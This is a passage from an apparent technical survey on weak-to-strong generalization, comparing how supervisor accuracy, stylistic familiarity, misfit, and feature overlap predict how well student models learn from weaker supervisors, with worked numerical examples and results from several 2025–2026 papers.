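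The best evidence that familiarity helps comes from three students that could learn from their own instruction-tuned versions. The instruction-tuned version was the best of 19 supervisors for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B, but the second worst for Qwen2 1.5B. So a supervisor that closely resembles the student can be very good or very poor, depending on the quality of its answers.

The win rates also depend on style. In a separate test, GPT-4 was the worst of seven supervisors, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its shorter answers. A strong supervisor may therefore score low only because the judge rated its student's writing style poorly.

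### Small students and strong reasoners

Mathematics problems have right answers, so they give a clearer test. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten student models on solutions to MATH problems. One comparison used Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen2.5 3B as supervisors. The other used QwQ 32B Preview, which wrote long solutions with many second thoughts, and Qwen2.5 32B, which wrote short ones. In each comparison, they kept only problems that both supervisors had solved, so every final answer was right and both training sets covered the same problems.

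The table shows each student's average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B supervisor | 3B supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2% | 54.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
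| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5% | 33.1% | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2% | 31.5% | 25.6% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2% | 54.3% | 57.6% | 53.3% |

All five students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and all five larger students did better with long ones. The small students did worse with long solutions partly because they learned to keep reconsidering without ever reaching an answer.

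The evidence that small students need small supervisors is weaker. The largest effect, a loss of 3.5 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B, comes mostly from one 40-problem test. The student solved two of those problems after learning from the 72B model and seven after learning from the 3B model. Li and colleagues also tried pairs of Gemma and Llama supervisors. Across all three pairs, the smaller supervisor was better in 10 of 15 comparisons with small students, but its average advantage was only about 0.3 points.

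For larger students, the larger supervisor won all 15 comparisons, sometimes by a tiny margin. Many of these students were bigger than the smaller supervisor, so the results are relevant to weak-to-strong training. They suggest that a more capable supervisor is better even when the weaker one's final answers are all correct. The design may understate this advantage, because it leaves out problems that only the more capable supervisor could solve.

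Li and colleagues attribute the small students' difficulties to solutions that differ too much from what those students would write. Some unfamiliar solutions still helped. When a fifth of the solutions came from the 72B model and the rest from the 3B model, Qwen2.5 3B reached 45.8%, about six points more than with either supervisor alone. The researchers chose this proportion because it did best on the same tests, so the gain may be somewhat exaggerated.

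### Familiar enough to learn from, different enough to teach

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, made a broader comparison using newer models. Eleven supervisors wrote long solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues trained five pretrained students separately on each supervisor's solutions, repeating every pairing three times. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests for some of the models.

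| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student: Qwen2.5 3B | Student: Qwen2.5 7B | Student: Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 92.3% | 31.2% | 50.0% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.1% | 29.6% | 47.3% | 77.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88.3% | 22.9% | 40.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.5% | 34.2% | 52.0% | 74.6% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 72.7% | 18.2% | 35.2% | 54.1% |

Qwen3 8B was almost ten points less accurate than Qwen3 30B Thinking but trained better 3B and 7B students. Across all eleven supervisors, the Spearman correlation between supervisor accuracy and student accuracy averages only about 0.2. It ranges from roughly 0 when the student is Qwen2.5 3B to 0.5 when it is Qwen3 14B.

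Familiarity alone was no better at predicting how well a teacher's solutions would train a student. Yang and colleagues measured familiarity by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to each token. Magistral Small's solutions were among the most familiar to Qwen2.5 7B, with an average surprisal of 0.55, and the student reached 47.6% after training on them. It reached 52.0% with Qwen3 8B's solutions, which averaged 0.65, but only 42.7% with GPT-OSS 20B's, which averaged 1.36.

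Yang and colleagues therefore combine surprisal with rank, the token's place in the student's list of likely next tokens:

rank-surprisal ratio = sum of ranks / sum of surprisals

A low ratio is better. A token that the student ranks second, with a probability of 40%, has a ratio of about 2.2. If its probability is 10% instead, the ratio falls to 0.9, because the student has more to learn from a token that it would rarely write but still ranks near the top. A token ranked 50th, with a probability of 0.1%, has a ratio of 7.2.

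Supervisors with lower ratios generally trained better students, and the Spearman correlation averaged 0.86 in absolute value. The ratio is practical for choosing a supervisor because it can be calculated without a training run or correct answers. But Yang and colleagues developed it while examining some of the same results, so it may work less well with new models.

*Beyond Imitation* (September 2026) still describes the choice of supervisor as an open problem. It proposes testing compatibility more directly, by giving the student the first part of a correct solution and measuring how often the student can finish it. *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) argues that the best supervisor depends on the dataset and changes as the student learns. If so, a score calculated before training could become outdated partway through.

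### Why closeness helps here

Two supervisors can differ in which questions they get wrong, which CAPA measures, or in how they write, which the compatibility scores measure. Suppose a copy of the student receives extra training in geometry and now solves geometry problems that the student gets wrong. Its solutions may still read like the student's. A model from another company might fail on exactly the same problems as the student but word its solutions very differently. The copy would probably be the better supervisor, because it writes like the student and knows things the student doesn't.

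Style matters little in classification, where the supervisor's whole answer may be "yes" or "no". But a written solution can run to thousands of tokens, and the student trains on all of them. Li and colleagues found that the tokens that became much more likely after training were mostly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But". A supervisor with an unfamiliar style can therefore lower g, the share of good corrections that a student adopts, even if it has just as much to teach.

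Checking the answers also removes much of the danger of using a supervisor similar to the student. A supervisor that shares the student's mistakes does harm mainly by confirming them, but Li and colleagues discarded solutions with wrong final answers. Their results are therefore compatible with Goel and colleagues' finding that students gain more when their errors overlap little with the supervisor's.

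Most of the evidence for closeness also comes from students that are weaker than their supervisors. A small student may lack the knowledge to follow a complicated solution, and Li and colleagues found that 1.5B students specialised in mathematics had less trouble than general ones of the same size. The student in weak-to-strong training can probably follow anything its supervisor writes, so closeness in style should matter less and the supervisor's mistakes should matter more.

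## Choosing by supervisor error and student disagreement

If a student doesn't learn some of its supervisor's mistakes, the two will still disagree on those questions after training. This remaining disagreement, called misfit, indicates how far the student has improved on its supervisor. Charikar and colleagues proved the first theorem connecting misfit with improvement and derived from it a rule for choosing between supervisors. Unlike CAPA, which compares a supervisor with a student that has not yet learned from it, misfit depends on what the student learned.

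### The misfit inequality

The theorem applies to tasks in which the answer is a number, such as the solubility of a molecule. A model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the true values. Misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's. The theorem is

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

It makes no assumptions about the supervisor, but it makes three about the student:

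- The set of possible students is convex, meaning that mixing the predictions of two possible students in any proportion gives the predictions of another possible student. This is true if training changes only the student's last linear layer, because averaging the weights of two such layers also averages their predictions.
- One of the possible students makes no errors.
- Training finds the possible student whose predictions are closest to the supervisor's, which in general takes unlimited data.

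To prove the inequality, let T be the true value for a question, W the supervisor's label and S the trained student's prediction. The supervisor's mistake, W − T, is the sum of W − S and S − T. Squaring this sum and averaging over all questions gives

supervisor error = misfit + student error + 2 × average of (W − S)(S − T)

The inequality follows if the last average is not negative. Suppose we move the student's predictions a small fraction t of the way from S towards T. Because the set is convex and includes a perfect student, the new predictions also belong to a possible student. Their average squared distance from the supervisor's labels is

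misfit + 2t × average of (W − S)(S − T) + t² × student error

If the average in the middle were negative, a small enough t would bring the total below the misfit, because t² shrinks faster than t. The new student would then be closer to the supervisor than S is. But S is the closest possible student, so the average cannot be negative.

W, S and T form a triangle with an angle of at least 90° at S, so the square of the side between W and T is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. If the weights in the last layer can take any value, the angle is exactly 90°, and the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by exactly the misfit. Charikar and colleagues found that this gain was almost equal to the misfit in simulations with small neural networks, including some in which the student could not represent the truth exactly.

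### When the larger error has the lower bound

Suppose a student has to predict a property of four molecules. Its pretrained representation doesn't distinguish the first molecule from the second, or the third from the fourth. The true value is 10 for both molecules in the first pair and 20 for both in the second. To minimise its squared error on the labels, the student predicts the average label for each pair. The table compares three hypothetical supervisors.

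| | Supervisor C | Supervisor D | Supervisor E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for the first pair | 11.5 and 10.5 | 12 and 9 | 17 and 7 |
| Labels for the second pair | 21.5 and 20.5 | 22 and 19 | 27 and 17 |
| Student's predictions | 11 and 21 | 10.5 and 20.5 | 12 and 22 |
| Supervisor error | 1.25 | 2.50 | 29.00 |
| Misfit | 0.25 | 2.25 | 25.00 |
| Student error | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4.00 |

D's error is twice as large as C's, but D trains the better student. D's mistakes mostly cancel within each pair, while C's labels are all too high. D has 1.25 more error than C but 2.00 more misfit. A less accurate supervisor has the smaller bound whenever its extra misfit exceeds its extra error.

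A large misfit is not enough to make a supervisor a good choice. E's student improves on E by 25, a hundred times as much as C's student improves on C, but it is still the worst of the three students. Charikar and colleagues suggest looking for supervisors with large misfits, but a larger misfit helps only if the supervisor's error grows by less than the misfit does.

Subtracting misfit from error also removes the effect of random noise. Suppose C's labels contained additional noise with mean zero and variance 0.5. C's error would rise to 1.75 and its misfit to 0.75, but the difference would still be 1.00. The noise cancels only if the student has enough labels to average it out.

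### The selection rule and its test

Charikar and colleagues propose training one copy of the student on each supervisor's labels and keeping the copy for which supervisor error minus misfit is smallest. They tested this rule on three molecular datasets, where the models predicted solubility (ESOL), the tendency to dissolve in fats (Lipop) and the energy change when a molecule moves into water (FreeSolv).

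The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules for 100 passes over the data. The eight supervisors were two-layer networks pretrained for only two passes. Their hidden size, the number of values a network uses to represent each part of its input, ranged from 8 to 96, while the student's was 768. For each task, the researchers trained only a linear layer on top of each network.

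Each cell below gives supervisor error minus misfit, followed by the student's actual error. Both are averages over three ways of splitting the data.

| Supervisor's hidden size | Lipop | ESOL | FreeSolv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.90 → 1.07 | −0.89 → 1.39 | 1.09 → 4.78 |
| 64 | 1.06 → 1.14 | −0.25 → 1.52 | 2.91 → 3.84 |
| 48 | 0.97 → 1.13 | −0.36 → 1.46 | 3.00 → 4.52 |
| 32 | 1.06 → 1.13 | −0.30 → 1.66 | −0.16 → 5.00 |
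| 24 | 1.03 → 1.12 | 0.49 → 1.63 | 6.50 → 6.59 |
| 16 | 1.15 → 1.20 | 0.26 → 1.88 | 4.86 → 7.36 |
| 12 | 1.15 → 1.19 | 0.01 → 3.44 | 2.98 → 9.51 |
| 8 | 1.20 → 1.24 | 0.26 → 3.42 | 6.76 → 10.45 |

On Lipop and ESOL, the rule selected the largest supervisor, which produced the best student. On FreeSolv it selected the supervisor of size 32, whose student ranked fourth. Always choosing the largest supervisor would have given the same results on Lipop and ESOL and a slightly lower error on FreeSolv (4.78 instead of 5.00).

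Supervisor size also ranked the students better than the rule did on ESOL and FreeSolv, but not on Lipop. The Spearman correlation with the ranking by student error is 0.93 for size and 0.64 for the rule on ESOL, 0.93 and 0.57 on FreeSolv, and 0.76 and 0.93 on Lipop.

Charikar and colleagues' tables don't list supervisor error separately from misfit, so they don't show which supervisor was most accurate. It was probably the largest one, since the supervisors differed only in size. If so, choosing the most accurate supervisor would have done at least as well as the rule on all three datasets.

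On FreeSolv, the supervisors of sizes 64 and 48 trained better students than the largest one. A less accurate supervisor could therefore have been the better choice here, though the rule did not identify one. The difference could also be due to chance, because the error of the largest supervisor's student had a standard deviation of 2.3 across the three splits.

A fairer test of dissimilarity would use supervisors with different training data. In another experiment, Charikar and colleagues trained a student to rate French reviews using eight supervisors from two model families, some pretrained on different collections of text. Gains again mostly rose with misfit, but the researchers didn't report which supervisor the rule would have chosen.

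### Why the bound failed on real data

All 24 students in the table had larger errors than the inequality allows. Five of the bounds are negative, which is impossible for an average squared error. The theorem's assumptions therefore did not hold closely enough for its bound to be reliable.

Charikar and colleagues prove a second version that allows for limited data and for a student that cannot represent the truth exactly. If ε is the error of the best possible student, their proof adds up to

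2ε + 2√(ε × supervisor error) + 2√(ε × distance from the trained student to the best possible one)

to the bound, even with unlimited data. The distance is again an average squared difference. These terms can be large even when ε is small. With an ε of 0.01, a supervisor error of 1 and a distance of 0.25, they add 0.32. That is more than the difference between the best and worst students on Lipop. Since the extra terms vary between supervisors, the supervisor with the smallest error minus misfit need not have the smallest full bound.

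A student that fails to learn can also have a large misfit. Suppose a failed training run on C's labels produces a student that predicts 0 for every molecule. Its misfit is 281.25, so its score under the rule is −280 and it ranks above all the other students, although its actual error is 250.

The same problem can arise in a student that trains successfully but has a poor representation. Charikar and colleagues showed this with an eight-layer network as the supervisor and a two-layer network as the student. The supervisor's labels were almost correct, so misfit measured how much accuracy the student had lost, and a worse student would get a better score. If the supervisor's error were 0.1 and the misfit 0.5, for example, the student's error would be about 0.6, but its score would be −0.4.

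A larger student can have this problem too. When Charikar and colleagues pretrained both networks on much less data, the two-layer network learned a better representation than the eight-layer network. Misfit again measured a loss when the two-layer network supervised the eight-layer one. Before interpreting a student's misfit as a gain, a trainer should therefore check that the student can do the task well when trained on correct labels.

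### What the rule needs to know

Misfit can be measured only after a student is trained, so the rule requires a separate training run for every supervisor. Using it takes no less work than training all the students and testing them.

Measuring supervisor error requires clean labels, though measuring misfit does not. A trainer who has clean labels can use them to test the students directly, without any assumptions about convexity or representation. Measured on the same questions, the rule's score equals the student's error plus twice the average of (W − S)(S − T). The rule therefore gives the same answer as the direct test when that average is zero, but can choose the wrong student when it isn't. This makes the rule useful mainly when the supervisors' errors are already known from earlier tests on the same kind of data and the clean labels are no longer available.

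Misfit cannot identify the best student without information about supervisor error, even if all the assumptions hold. Suppose the true values in the example were 11 and 21 instead of 10 and 20. The labels, the students' predictions and the misfits would stay the same, but C's student would be perfect and D's would have an error of 0.25. Li and Cai prove this more generally for mixtures of supervisors. Even when a trainer can calculate every mixture's gain without correct labels, those gains may not determine which mixture trains the best student.

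### Classification and other kinds of student

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the inequality to classification. They replace squared error with cross-entropy, which is low when a model gives high probability to the right answer. Misfit becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a yes/no question, if the student gives "yes" a probability of s and the supervisor gives it w, the misfit is

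s × log(s/w) + (1 − s) × log((1 − s)/(1 − w))

The misfit depends on the order in which the student and supervisor are compared. If the student predicts 90% and the supervisor predicts 50%, the misfit is 0.37, but swapping the two gives 0.51. Ordinary training on weak labels minimises the swapped version, so the theorem requires a different training objective.

It also requires a different kind of student. A standard classifier turns the output of its last layer into probabilities, and the set of such classifiers isn't convex, because averaging the probabilities of two of them doesn't generally give those of a third. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore give the student k classification layers and train a weighted average of their probabilities. This adds an error term proportional to √(c/k), where c is the number of classes. With 100 layers, √(c/k) is about 0.14 for two classes but 3.2 for the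 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In their experiments, increasing k brought misfit and gain closer together on every dataset except ImageNet.

The result still assumes that the student can represent the truth, and it doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Suppose a supervisor gives the right answer a probability of 51% on each of two yes/no questions. A student that gives it 99% on one and 49% on the other has a lower cross-entropy (0.36 against 0.67) but gets only one question right, while the supervisor gets both right.

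Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the inequality on language and image tasks. Students with larger misfits had lower cross-entropy, but misfit was consistently larger than the gain, partly because the students could not represent the truth exactly. These experiments also kept the supervisor the same and varied the student, so they provide evidence about which student learns best from a given supervisor, but not about which supervisor to choose.

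Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, do without both convexity and the assumption that the student can represent the truth. Instead of analysing one supervisor and one student, they average over many possible training runs with different data and random seeds. For squared error, their inequality adds the term

2 × √(student error × distance from the student to the average supervisor)

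to the bound. The average supervisor combines the predictions of all the supervisors that could have led to the same student. If the average student error is 0.5 and the average squared distance is 0.02, the term adds 0.2. For cross-entropy, a similar term appears, and writing the misfit as a cross-entropy instead of a KL divergence adds another for the uncertainty of the student's predictions.

Xu and colleagues prove that the extra term can disappear in a simple linear model with fewer training examples than input dimensions. As the student becomes very large, it approaches the average supervisor while its misfit with any particular supervisor stays above zero, so it outperforms its supervisor on average.

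This version is harder to use for choosing a supervisor. Its extra term includes the student error that the trainer wants to predict, and the average supervisor is generally impossible to calculate. The inequality also describes average results over repeated training, so a trainer could use it to compare two ways of producing supervisors but not two particular supervisors. To approximate the average supervisor, Xu and colleagues combined the predictions of several supervisors fine-tuned on separate parts of the data. Students trained on the combined predictions had lower test loss than students with one supervisor, mainly because averaging reduced the random variation between supervisors.

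## Which of a supervisor's errors the student's features pass on

Several researchers have used the two models' internal features to predict which mistakes a student will copy, because these features, unlike misfit, are available before training.

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and its last layer computes an answer as a weighted sum of those numbers. A feature is a direction in the space of representations that corresponds to a quantity that varies between inputs and that the last layer can use. In a network that estimates age from photographs, one direction might track grey hair and another the depth of wrinkles. If only the last layer is trained, the network can produce only answers that are weighted sums of its features.

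A supervisor and its student may share some feature directions but not others. The student can't copy errors that lie in directions only the supervisor has, so the difference can be useful. But if part of the right answer lies in a direction only the student has, the supervisor can't teach that part.

### Errors from limited training data

*Discrepancies are Virtue* analyses a supervisor that could express the right answer almost exactly but has seen too few examples to find it. The supervisor learns from n examples with numerical labels, which contain random noise with variance σ², and then labels N new inputs for the student. Both models train only their last layer, on fixed features.

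Let p be the number of directions the supervisor uses, q the number the student uses, and k the number they share, with partly aligned directions counting as fractions. The average squared errors caused by the noise are

supervisor error = σ² × p / (n − p − 1)

student error = σ² × [k + (q/N) × (p − k)] / (n − p − 1)

The noise leaves each of the supervisor's weights slightly wrong. The student learns the resulting errors along directions it shares with the supervisor, because they form a consistent pattern. Extra weak labels don't help, since they all repeat that pattern. Errors along directions that only the supervisor has are unrelated to anything the student represents, so they act like random noise and average out. The factor q/N remains because a model with q adjustable weights fits about that share of the noise in N labels by chance.

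In the paper's example, a supervisor recognises a car's brand from its design and a student recognises it from the logo. If the supervisor gives too much weight to some detail of the design, its mistakes are almost unrelated to the logos, so the student can't learn them as a rule. The supervisor would still repeat these mistakes if it labelled the same pictures again. Whether an error is random or systematic therefore depends partly on the student.

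According to these formulas, a less accurate supervisor can train a much better student. In the following example, each supervisor has learned from 1,000 labelled examples, and the student uses 100 directions and learns from 2,000 weak labels.

| | First supervisor | Second supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Directions used | 200 | 300 |
| Directions shared with the student | 90 | 10 |
| Supervisor error | 0.25σ² | 0.43σ² |
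| Student error | 0.12σ² | 0.035σ² |

The second supervisor has about 70% more error than the first, but its student has less than a third as much error as the first supervisor's student.

The theory assumes that neither model makes large errors from lacking the features for the right answer, and the formulas leave such errors out. Directions that the models don't share are also uncorrelated in this theory, so the right answer must lie almost entirely in the shared directions. For example, a car's design and logo can both identify its brand only if they are correlated with each other, and that correlation counts as a shared direction. If the models shared no directions, the student would learn nothing from the supervisor.

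### Experiments on feature overlap

In simulations, the errors closely matched the formulas. The student used 100 directions and the supervisor used 200. When they shared 10, the student could outperform both its supervisor and a copy of itself trained directly on the supervisor's labelled examples. When they shared 90, it outperformed the supervisor but not the copy. When the label noise was low, the student sometimes failed to outperform even the supervisor, because there was little to average out.

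The low-overlap student did better mainly because it copied less noise, and it learned almost nothing about the task. The published settings imply that the right answers had a variance of only about 0.0003, compared with 0.01 for the label noise. On average, the 10 directions the low-overlap student shared with its supervisor accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the right answers, while the 90 the high-overlap student shared accounted for about 36%. With 1,000 labelled examples and 2,000 weak labels, the low-overlap student's error would be about 0.00055, compared with 0.0014 for the high-overlap student. A model that always predicted zero would have a lower error than either, at about 0.0003.

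*Discrepancies are Virtue* also reports a test in which models estimated people's ages from 23,708 photographs of faces. The student was CLIP ViT-B/32, and the supervisors were five ResNet image models with 18 to 152 layers. PGR tended to be higher when the supervisor shared a smaller proportion of its directions with the student.

The overlap figures, however, probably don't measure how similar the models were. The models' representations had different lengths, so the researchers matched them with a random rotation, which gives almost exactly the overlap expected from two random sets of directions. ResNet50 used 522 directions and the student 443, and the shorter representation had 768 numbers. Random directions would give an overlap of 443 × 522 / 768 ≈ 301.1, and the reported figure is 301.06. The other four supervisors fit the same pattern. The proportion of shared directions was about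 87% for the two smallest ResNets and 58% for the three largest, so the trend in PGR could simply reflect the supervisor's size.

The student's test error also tended to be lower with ResNet50 or ResNet152 as its supervisor than with ResNet18, but this may only be because the larger networks produced better labels. A test on film reviews has the same weakness, because its supervisors were four sizes of the language model BERT and the proportion of shared directions fell with each increase in size.

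Adding noise to the supervisors' training labels raised PGR on the face photographs, the film reviews and a third task, recognising coloured digits. This fits the theory, since noise creates errors that a student can average out. The higher PGR doesn't show that noisier supervisors trained more accurate students, because PGR can rise when the supervisor gets worse.

### What the supervisor cannot express

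*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* deals with a supervisor that has plenty of data but lacks some of the features it needs. The theory concerns each model's main features, those that the training sample is large enough to estimate reliably. It compares the student with a copy trained on correct labels. For large samples, the average squared difference between their predictions is approximately

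gap = ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / N

Here y is the list of right answers to the student's N training questions. P_w keeps the part of any list of answers that the supervisor's main features can express, so (I − P_w)y is the part of the right answers that the supervisor misses. Applying P_s to this keeps the part that the student's main features could have expressed. The student doesn't learn this part because the weak labels don't contain it.

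In a small example from the paper, the right answer is a number y with variance 1. One of the student's features is exactly y. The supervisor's only useful feature mixes y with an unrelated quantity z, and 60% of the feature's variance comes from y. The best prediction from this feature is about 0.6y + 0.49z. Its error is 0.40, of which 0.16 comes from the missing 0.4y and 0.24 from the added z.

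The student's main feature can't express z, so on new questions the student predicts about 0.6y, with an error of only 0.16. It has removed the supervisor's use of z but copied the supervisor's underestimate of y, even though its own features would allow a perfect answer. The student still fits its training labels almost perfectly, because it has enough minor features to memorise the effect of z on each training question, but this memorisation hardly changes its predictions on new questions.

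### A score that needs no correct answers

The formula for the gap contains the right answers, which a trainer usually doesn't have, so the paper scores a supervisor by the worst case. The score is the largest value of ‖P_s(I − P_w)v‖ over all answer vectors v of length 1. A score near 0 means that the supervisor can express almost everything the student can, while a score near 1 means that the student can fully express some pattern that the supervisor can't express at all. Supervisors with low scores should train better students.

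To calculate the score, a trainer runs both models on the student's training questions and records their representations. This requires access to the models' internal activations, but no correct answers or fine-tuning. The trainer must also choose four settings, which determine how many features count as main ones and how strongly each model's training suppresses weak features.

The researchers tested the score on 200 supervisors and eight datasets:

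| Task | Student | Number of supervisors | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting properties of molecules | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | 3 |
| Judging basic moral questions | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 embedding models | 2 |
| Science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 language models | 3 |

In each test, the researchers kept the student and task the same, changed the supervisor, and measured the student's final error. Goel and colleagues' correlation across tasks could not provide this kind of comparison. Lower scores went with lower student error on all eight datasets, and the researchers describe the correlations as strong. They trained only a last layer for the first two groups of tasks, but fine-tuned the whole of Qwen-7B for the third, which goes well beyond what the theory covers.

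The score also captured differences that model size did not. Some transformers with a hidden size of 64 trained better students than others with a hidden size of 128, probably because the smaller ones had been pretrained for longer. Among the smaller language models, the score still predicted student error well, but size predicted it poorly.

In the Qwen-7B tests, however, the researchers tried several settings for each dataset and reported the best result. Someone choosing a supervisor for a new task couldn't find the best settings without training several students and testing them against correct answers. With the worst settings the researchers tried, the Spearman correlation was still about 0.6.

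It is unclear whether the score adds any information beyond the supervisor's accuracy, because the researchers compared it with measures of model size but not with accuracy. The 28 language models ranged from about 60 to 770 million parameters, so some were probably much better supervisors than others by any measure. A score that merely identified the more capable models could have produced the same correlation.

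Taken at face value, the results favour a supervisor that shares the student's features. Features that only the supervisor has neither raise nor lower the score.

### Which difference matters more

The two theories seem to lead to opposite advice because one covers errors from limited data and the other covers errors from missing features. A real supervisor makes both kinds. A student can average out errors from limited data if it lacks the features involved, but it cannot repair errors from missing features using the labels.

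Suppose the student uses two independent directions, a and b, each with a variance of 1. Supervisor F uses the same two. Supervisor G uses a and c, where c is unrelated to the right answer. Because of limited training data, every weight in both supervisors is 0.3 too high. If the right answer is a + 0.2b, F's labels are 1.3a + 0.5b and G's are 1.3a + 0.3c. With enough labels, F's student copies both of F's mistakes. G's student copies the mistake about a, averages out c, and learns nothing about b.

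| Right answer | Error of F | Error of F's student | Error of G | Error of G's student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| a + 0.2b | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| a + 0.5b | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

When b is irrelevant, the supervisors are equally accurate, but G's student has half the error of F's student. When b has a weight of 0.2, G is the less accurate supervisor and still trains the better student. At a weight of 0.5, F is the better choice. The two students are equally good at a weight of 0.3, the size of F's mistake about b. At lower weights, a student is better off learning nothing about b than learning about it from F.

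Without correct answers, neither measure is enough to choose between F and G. G shares only half its directions with the student, so a trainer going by the overlap would choose G in all three rows. G also misses b completely, so a trainer going by the label-free score would choose F in all three. The misfit of G's student is 0.09 in every row, so it can't be used to tell how much b matters either. A trainer would need some correct labels to find out.

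### Skills the student already has

In this example, the student starts with no weight on b, so it doesn't use what G can't teach. A pretrained student may already be able to use b. Moniri and Hassani's result on easy and hard features covers this case, and they prove it for two-layer neural networks whose features can change during training. The supervisor teaches only the easy component of the right answer, which is specific to the task. The student retains from pretraining the hard component, which is common to many tasks.

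A supervisor therefore doesn't have to cover the whole task. A small model trained on one company's support categories could have low overall accuracy because it misinterprets many customers' messages. It might still teach the categories to a student that already interprets messages far better, since the categories may be all the student needs to learn from it.

Moniri and Hassani's analysis covers a single training step on the network's first layer. With longer training, the student might forget the hard component, because the weak labels contain no trace of it and the student can match them better by ignoring it.

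This could happen with supervisor G. Suppose the right answer is a + 0.5b, and G's student starts with the correct weight on b and no weight on a. If training changed only the weight on a, the student's error would fall to 0.09. But ordinary training moves both weights towards the values that fit G's labels, so the weight on b shrinks as the weight on a grows. The error reaches its lowest point, about 0.13, when both weights are two-thirds of the way there, and then rises to 0.34. Stopping at the lowest point still doesn't make G the better supervisor, because F's student has an error of about 0.06 at the same point.

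### Gains without a more capable student

A student can improve on its supervisor even when both have the same features. Moniri and Hassani show this for ridge regression, which discourages large weights by adding a penalty to the training objective. A supervisor whose penalty is too small fits some of the noise in its training labels, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove part of that noise. If the supervisor's penalty is at or above the best value, the student cannot outperform the supervisor.

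This gain only makes up for poor tuning of the supervisor. Under the assumptions of the analysis, a supervisor with the best penalty already has the lowest expected error possible with its labelled data. Tuning the supervisor would therefore work at least as well as relying on the student to correct it.

Moniri and Hassani describe another way a student can improve on a well-tuned supervisor. If the student's penalty is lighter on the directions that matter for the task and heavier on the rest, the student keeps more of the right answer and less of the noise. They suggest that better pretraining or a more suitable architecture could give a student this advantage.

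*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) also removes the penalty. Its supervisor and student use the same features and training rule, and both train until they fit their labels exactly. The student can still outperform the supervisor if the number of weak labels is in the right range.

When there are fewer labels than directions in the student's features, the student doesn't have enough information to reproduce the supervisor, so it loses some of the supervisor's knowledge and some of its noise. Features usually vary much more along some directions than others, so the loss is uneven and can remove more noise than knowledge. The student learns too little of the right answer if it has too few labels, and copies the supervisor's noise if it has too many. Depending on the noise and on how unevenly the features vary, the student may improve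 on the supervisor with any number of labels below the number of directions, only within one range, or within two separate ranges.

The result is compatible with *Discrepancies are Virtue*, whose formulas give no gain when the models have identical features. Those formulas assume that the student has more labels than directions.

In a second model, Zeinalpour and Najafi give the student more features than the supervisor. If labels are scarcer than features, the student again improves only within a limited range of label numbers. If features are scarcer, it improves only if it has more than a certain number of them, and extra labels then help. The scarcer resource determines how much of the supervisor's error the student filters out. They also cite a large study of language models in which extra weak labels eventually removed the student's gain over its supervisor.

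The supervisor therefore doesn't have to be smaller than the student, or even different from it. These results also show why comparisons between supervisors should use the same number of labels. A student with fewer labels might do better because it copied less noise, even if its supervisor was no better.

### From linear models to language models

Most of these theories assume that training changes only the last layer. The researchers justify this with evidence that fine-tuning a large pretrained model often changes its features very little. But as Moniri and Hassani point out, Burns and colleagues got substantially larger weak-to-strong gains from fine-tuning the whole model than from training only the last layer. Moniri and Hassani study two-layer networks whose features do change, but these networks are still far simpler than a language model.

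The Qwen-7B results are the best evidence that the theory of missing features applies to language models. The score used only activations from before fine-tuning, yet it predicted student error after fine-tuning had changed the whole model. However, the supervisors all had fewer than a billion parameters, the student trained for one pass over the data, and the tasks required only a label. When a supervisor writes whole solutions, the student also learns from its style and reasoning, which these theories don't cover.

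It is also unclear how much of a language model's error comes from limited data and how much from missing features. When Goel and colleagues retrained their models on the other half of the data, about a tenth of the predictions changed, so limited data probably accounts for a noticeable share of the error. A trainer could estimate the split for a particular supervisor by retraining it on different examples and comparing the two sets of labels. Errors that change probably come from limited data, and a student with different features may average them out. Errors that stay the same are more likely to come from missing features, which the student can correct only with its own knowledge from pretraining or a supervisor with different features.
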